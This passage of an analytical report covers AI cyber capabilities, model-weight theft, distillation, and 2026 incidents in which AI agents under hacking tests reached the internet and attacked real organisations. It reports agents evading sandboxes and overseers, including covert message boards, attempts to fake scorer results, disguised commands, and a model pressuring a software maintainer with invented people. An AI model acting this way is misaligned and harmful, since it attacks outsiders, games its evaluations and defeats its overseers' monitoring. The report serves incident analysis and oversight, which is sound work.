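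The remaining cost is running the model. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users can rent the hardware that a model this large needs. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, although good benchmark scores don't guarantee that a small model can carry out a long attack.

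### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

If open release matters most, the useful measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the best closed models have just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb (2026), gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

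Epoch AI's main index combines many benchmarks. Its separate cyber index combines about fifteen, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit. AISI wrote its own tests, so their questions are less likely to be in any model's training data. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically educated novice and eight needed an expert with ten years' experience, so a finding that two models match at the top level is based on only eight tasks.

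AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compares open models with earlier closed ones. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research made a similar comparison using 291 tasks, which it graded by how long they take a human.

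| Tester | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Leading models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | Open models | 5.7 months |
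| CAISI, September 2026 | Cyber evaluations | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Averaging these lags or reading them as a trend would be a mistake. Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly between its two measurements, while AISI's latest cyber lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The testers also disagree about whether open models are relatively strong at hacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December model overall and a newer one, from February, on cyber tasks. By contrast, Epoch AI's results suggest a longer lag in cyber than in general ability, though it measured the two on different models.

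It matters whether GLM-5.3 is four months behind the closed models or six or seven. Z.AI released it in August 2026, so a four-month lag puts it level with the closed models of April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. A lag of six or seven months puts it level with models from before those jumps.

Anthropic's test supports the shorter lag. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 developed a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in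 showing that open release is dangerous, but CAISI, which sells no models, ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks.

The AI security firm Irregular found a much wider gap. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, in which the model had to get into protected services, set up new connections through the network and coordinate work on several machines. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

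These results may be compatible, because Anthropic's figure is for building a single exploit, while Irregular's scenarios need many actions to succeed in a row. Suppose one model gets each step right 97% of the time and another 90%. They would score similarly on a one-step test, but the first would complete a 20-step chain 54% of the time and the second 12%.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If attempts were independent, ten would give at least one success 72% of the time at Anthropic's rate for GLM-5.3 and 78% of the time at its rate for Mythos. They may not be independent, because a model might always succeed on some flaws and always fail on others. In any case, counting a model as capable if it succeeds at least once overstates the threat to defenders only if attackers cannot afford to try again, and open models are cheap to run.

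*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also found the model reaching correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. This happened in separate tests from the three completed attacks, so it is not a reason to dismiss them. But it makes scores less reliable when they reward correct answers without checking how the model got them.

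### From simulated attacks to real ones

Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. So criminals or spies do use open-weight models. But the number of countries is little guide to the harm done, because it would be the same whether the attacks failed or closed hospitals. It also doesn't show how much the model helped, since the hackers might have managed with older tools.

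High scores in simulations predict real damage only if the simulation resembles a real target. AISI's networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that stalls at step 11 there would probably do worse against a well-run bank. It might do well against a small clinic where nobody watches the network. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment was more realistic because the browser and its flaws were real, but building an exploit is only part of an attack.

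Attackers may also choose a cheaper model over one that scores better. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on both of AISI's tests, but a full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19, against $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Opus 4.5. Someone who launches thousands of attacks on poorly protected targets may prefer the cheaper model. CrowdStrike's finding is consistent with this, but Ding and Anderson do not say which DeepSeek model the hackers used, and GLM-5.3 had been available for only about two months.

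The simulations give evidence about what an attacker could attempt. Predicting harm would also require knowing how many people try, how often they succeed against real defences, and how much damage each success does. CrowdStrike's count cannot provide a fair test, which would involve following similar organisations before and after a major open release and comparing their losses, while accounting for other changes in crime.

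It would also have to count attacks that open models helped to stop. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

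## Theft, copying and leaks from AI developers

A dangerous capability can spread beyond its developer without anyone there deciding to release it. A thief can steal the model's weights, or a careless recipient can leak them. A competitor can open ordinary accounts and copy the model's abilities by distillation. An intruder can break into a supplier that holds part of the developer's work. The developer may notice some of these losses within days and never notice others, and it cannot undo any of them.

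### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not delete copies people had already downloaded. The leak caused little known harm. The models were weak by today's standards, and Meta let almost anyone download their successor that July.

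The American research organisation RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that one of the best models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked" in at least one case and arguably two, citing news reports about LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the copy apparently came from someone outside the company who had permission to use the model, so better security at the developers' own offices would not have helped.

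### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level is based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Who might attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who try the same thing on everybody |
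| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and skilled groups with higher priorities elsewhere |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
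| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same few states, when they want one target above nearly all others |

RAND claims less for level 5, the highest, than for the levels below it. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker its level is defined against, while a level 5 system could "plausibly" be said to stop most of its attacker's operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt at a standard for that level.

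Many of the measures are ordinary discipline. Level 2 requires a company to keep weights on servers and off individual employees' devices. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did this would fail level 2 even if its other defences were good. Level 3 requires the company to give fewer people access and to use software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. It also requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company.

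Levels 3, 4 and 5 call for two, four and eight independent layers of security. Eight layers that all rely on the same administrator's account would not count as independent.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

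RAND's experts also estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each of 38 ways of stealing the weights. In one example from a RAND press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of succeeding by finding and using a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. These figures assume the target has only level 1 security, so they overstate the risk to a company with stronger security.

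### How long it takes to move the weights

The files are large, which gives defenders an advantage they do not have with a short piece of exploit code. If a model has *N* weights stored at *b* bytes each, and data can leave at *r* bytes a second, copying the model out takes

*t* = *N* × *b* / *r*

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. At 125 megabytes a second, the speed of a good office connection, copying it takes 2.2 hours, so a thief could start after the security staff go home and finish the same evening. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 11.6 days. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, usually stored at two bytes each, so copying it would take 17 minutes at the higher speed and a day and a half at the lower one. A fixed limit on transfer speed therefore delays the theft of a large model longer than that of a small one.

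The limit delays a theft but doesn't prevent it, so it helps only if someone is looking for signs of theft during the delay. A company that reviews its records once a month gains almost nothing from a delay of 11.6 days.

From level 4 upwards, RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data. Its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate customers, while others thought they would be useless and harm the business.

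A rough calculation helps explain the disagreement. A person reading a model's answer as it appears might receive 200 bytes a second. One megabyte a second could then serve 5,000 people at once, which is plenty for a research team. A public service with a million simultaneous readers would need 200 megabytes a second, and at that speed an intruder could copy out a terabyte in under an hour and a half. The company could spread its readers over many machines and limit each machine's outgoing data separately. How much that helps depends on whether an intruder who reached one machine could also reach the others.

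### Who would notice a theft of weights

A developer might not notice a theft. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Several of its national security experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultancy Gladstone AI learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. The company's name is not public, and the stolen property could have been model weights or something much less valuable.

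A developer that discovered a theft could fix the weakness and warn others, but it could not switch off the stolen copy. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), which would not deter a government.

A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, however, since publishing it would also help enemies and domestic criminals. Such a theft would spread the capability less than the LLaMA leak did. But the stolen copy would be only as secure as the intelligence agency holding it, and the NSA failed to keep its EternalBlue exploit secret.

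### The Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at level 3 or slightly below, which would stop most criminals but not a capable state. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim.

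Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the newspaper a similar assessment on the record. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments. It said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The Greek news site Newsit reports that OpenAI replied that securing its models was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, some of them relying on AI.

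Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable, because an assessor who cannot see the internal controls may miss good ones as well as bad ones. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August 2026 risk report. As Faisal describes it, the report treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods as "out of scope" for the company's safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met that standard. Protection against insiders starts at level 3 on RAND's scale, so the admission fits a rating slightly below 3 quite well. OpenAI's reply is compatible with almost any level.

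The companies have a commercial reason not to improve their security. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* lists what a higher level of security would require, including systems cut off from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer staff with access. Rosen told the newspaper that this would slow the work of improving models and carry a real economic cost. A company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. That is a good argument for making the standard compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

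### Breaches at suppliers

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches that came to light in October 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts, where they reached payment information and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and partly built models. In the second, on 24 October, someone broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks AI's servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files, some holding customer data.

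In the second case, the safety of a customer's files depended on a company two steps away, which the customer may never have heard of. Customers usually learn of such a breach only when the supplier tells them. Fireworks AI notified those affected, and it brought in outside investigators after the first breach. A customer cannot undo the theft of a dataset or a half-trained model by replacing it, as it could with a password or a payment card. Neither breach is known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model. Much of Fireworks AI's business is running open-weight models, whose weights were never secret.

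The newsletter thezvi reported in October 2026 that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use for much of their work, through weaknesses at a third party. The testers apparently did no damage. Thieves with the same access might not have found any model weights, but they could have read what researchers had learned about building the models.

Such know-how is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak. The thief would still have to pay for training, much as Pakistan had to build its own centrifuges from the designs that Khan took.

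### Distillation through ordinary accounts

To distil another company's model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model on them. This gives the developer a large sample of the original model's behaviour in the fields the questions cover, while the weights stay with the original company.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. The clearest difference is whether the model's developer has given permission. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and its terms of service forbid distilling them.

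On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September document, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named at least seven developers and gave much larger figures, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

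| Anthropic's report | Developer | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
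| September 2026 | Z.AI | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The February totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. One of Moonshot's later campaigns sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day from each. Checking accounts individually would reveal nothing odd about that volume. Anthropic says it noticed patterns across accounts, such as identical wording and shared payment methods. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

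These numbers all come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and the company's February post uses the campaigns to argue for those restrictions.

The accusation has some outside support. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September. Large-scale copying therefore probably took place, but these reports do not confirm Anthropic's counts.

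Anthropic says it has closed the accounts, but it can't take back the answers, and a rival may publish a model trained on them. Anthropic also says such models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. That is plausible, because programming answers teach a model to program but contain few refusals for it to imitate. But a copier can add its own limits, as Moonshot says it did with the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in a statement that thezvi quotes.

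A developer can also make copying easier by mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide these reasoning traces because they make valuable training material. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported on 26 October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction", which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. OpenAI has apparently fixed it, since thezvi listed a repaired flaw in OpenAI's API under distillation that month. Xint's demonstration does not show that a rival had used the flaw, but anyone who collected traces before the repair could still have them.

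### How much of a rival's progress does copying explain?

Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security says more cautiously that their efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Neither estimates how much copying contributed. A developer can count the requests it receives but usually can't see what a rival did with the answers.

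The volumes are large enough to matter for post-training. DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times as many. Not every exchange would make a useful example, though, since DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to grade answers instead of writing them.

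The same volumes are too small to replace training a base model. If each of MiniMax's exchanges ran to 1,000 words, together they would equal about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek said it used to train its V3 model. Anyone copying a model this way still needs their own base model, and the chips and engineers to build it.

The lag of a few months between open-weight and closed models could result from either copying or independent research. A company that copies must wait for something to copy, and one that does its own research with fewer chips will also tend to be late. Copying and research can also overlap. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and help design new models. An engineer who uses Claude to develop an original idea is still doing research, even if the account is fraudulent.

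MiniMax could measure the effect of copying by training the same base model with and without Claude's answers. Outsiders could track the companies' progress after a developer shuts down a large campaign. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. If most of the companies' progress came from copying, they should fall behind in those fields more than in others after a shutdown. A shortage of chips would be more likely to slow them in every field.

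Z.AI offers a partial test of this kind. Anthropic claims, according to Infobae, that Z.AI first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Yet Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, at building exploits. Z.AI also collected reasoning from the newer Opus 4.8, so copying may have helped a lot. But if Anthropic is right that Fable's defences held, Z.AI probably developed a substantial part of GLM-5.3's cyber ability itself, and better protection of American models would have delayed GLM-5.3 without preventing it.

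## Accidents during the testing of dangerous models

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers while the developers, or a contractor working for them, were testing how well the models could hack. The tests used practice networks that were supposed to be closed.

### Why testers turn safeguards off

A developer can only find out whether a model can break into a network by letting it try. If the model refuses, or a filter blocks its answer, the score is a poor measure of what someone could do with stolen weights or a good jailbreak. Testers therefore often run cyber tests without the filters and monitoring used on the public version.

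In a typical test, the tester hides a piece of data, called the flag, on a practice machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. The model has fewer safeguards than usual to stop it attacking the wrong target. Outsiders are therefore safe only if the practice network really is isolated, which depends on the competence of whoever set it up.

Irregular, the firm that tested GLM-5.3, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a test without internet access can be unrealistic, because real attackers use the internet. Even an offline test usually needs some way for the model to install software.

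### What OpenAI assumed about its sandbox

The largest accident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access. Its agents, copies of a model that can run programs and work through a long task alone, could install approved software from an internal server.

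OpenAI relied on this server to supply packages without giving the agents a way out of their sandboxes. But the server could reach the internet and had unreported flaws, and many sandboxes shared the same login to it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the software was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. This was a common-cause failure, because the agents used the same server both to get out and to find each other.

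### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents for it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

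The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. Responders then discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the June responders had identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it in early July. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Because there were so many warnings, this was probably not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense.

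The delay may also have affected the model. The research model that led the later attack was in training while the message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing its inputs and outputs. The agent instead gained access to where the program was stored, copied the program, and earned a reward.

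### The attack on Hugging Face

That week OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. METR found that about 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Most of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, accounted for less of it.

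The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company's live service. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access to several parts of the infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also used an account at another company for storage and broke into a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal.

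Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to the timeline that the blogger Dubach summarises. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

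OpenAI's next alarm, on 19 July, was about a different problem. Agents had by then taken over part of the company's own research infrastructure. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. The discovery came nine days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's live systems, and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

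### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, and went to look. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, also thought the agent was exploring what it could do and was not trying to break things, according to Fortune (2026).

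METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed an answer key. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. So they looked for ways to fake a legitimate success or alter the record, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

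METR's account fits the attack better because it explains why agents that already had the flags continued. OpenAI's account may fit the beginning, when agents were asking each other for public material about the tests. Hiding the answers more carefully would address the theft that OpenAI describes, but an agent trying to tamper with the marking would still have a reason to break out.

The two reports also seem to conflict on tampering. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports may be describing different records. Investigators rely heavily on transcripts to reconstruct what happened, so they need to know which records they can trust.

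Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI for the investigation, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit excluded the warnings during training and OpenAI's response, so the account of those weeks relies largely on what OpenAI reported.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

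Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database of several hundred records. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

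The three incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random 1% of the transcripts, they would have had only a 6% chance of picking any of the six, so reading more transcripts by hand would have been a poor way to find the problem. Checking before the first run whether the machines could reach an outside website would have been much easier.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete, and in September the company reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search had missed a whole set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

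Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends), because the models had apparently mistaken their targets for part of the exercise. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with stronger hints that the target was real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

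Two other parts of the July account now look too favourable. Anthropic had been encouraged that the research model stopped once it recognised a real target, but the model kept attacking in most reruns. According to the September account, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which was in the July post.

### Irregular's part

The Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own test environment, so Irregular did not cause it. But OpenAI reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular ran the test environments in that case and in Anthropic's and Meta's. In the Meta case, a model reached the internet after a similar misconfiguration and exploited a flaw in a real outside service, according to the AI Incident Database. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, though Meta had not confirmed this publicly.

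Irregular's explanation focuses on one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and did not notice that it matched a real but little-known web domain. The internet connection was on, and in a handful of runs models from several customers attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

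Irregular maintains that the problem came from a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, in which each of the three incidents had a different scenario and only the first involved a matching name. Anthropic's account is more credible because it describes each incident separately and acknowledges mistakes on both sides. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

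Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's defence that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is true, but an open connection reflects no better on the tester than a clever escape would. The open connection also exposed outsiders to models from three competing developers at once, which matters for the total risk.

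### The UK institute's tests

AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled to see what someone could do by misusing them. Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to the institute's statement in Cyber Daily. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

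AISI had assumed that agents with internet access would stay within the exercise. According to the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. The tests began four days after OpenAI's announcement, which could have been a reason to check the instructions first.

AISI and Anthropic later reviewed the most serious attempt. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When researchers replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

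About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's far lower one, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and the institute counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's three incidents were all successful break-ins.

| Case | Wrong assumption | Who discovered it | Time to discovery | Known harm | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A shared software server could not become a way out | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Access cut after 2 days; OpenAI made the link after 9 | Private code and data copied; administrator-level access | 1 day after OpenAI made the link |
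| Anthropic, first three incidents | The test network had no internet connection | Anthropic, in a special review | About 3 months for the earliest | Three organisations breached; credentials and data taken; records deleted | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | The same | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | About 7 months | Outside systems breached | Announced the following month |
| AISI | Agents with internet access would keep to the exercise | AISI | 3 days at most | None known | 7 days |

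### Safety culture or carelessness

The disclosures could be a sign of a working safety culture. OpenAI disclosed its incident within a day of making the connection, and let outside researchers read its agents' private reasoning. Anthropic searched for incidents that the victims had not noticed, then published a correction that made its models look worse. One company's admission led another to check its own records, which is how high-reliability theorists think organisations should learn.

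OpenAI deserves a little less credit for speed, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long. A good safety culture should also catch problems early, and the companies were much better at disclosing accidents than at noticing them. The June alarm at OpenAI reached the right people, but they let the run continue, and their leaders did not learn of the message board. Sagan found similar failures to pass on bad news in the nuclear commands.

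An established security firm would probably not have made these mistakes in the tests that Irregular ran. Professionals hired to test a network by breaking into it normally agree with the client beforehand which systems they may touch. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents contained such a limit, and apparently nobody checked that the connection was closed.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents used previously unknown flaws. Security firms also make basic mistakes. One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package was a security company's malware scanner. The model stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems. A fair comparison would require data on how often established firms fail when they test equally capable models. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders,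 but Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has signed an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff. This should allow a more thorough investigation than the six days at OpenAI did.

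### What changed afterwards

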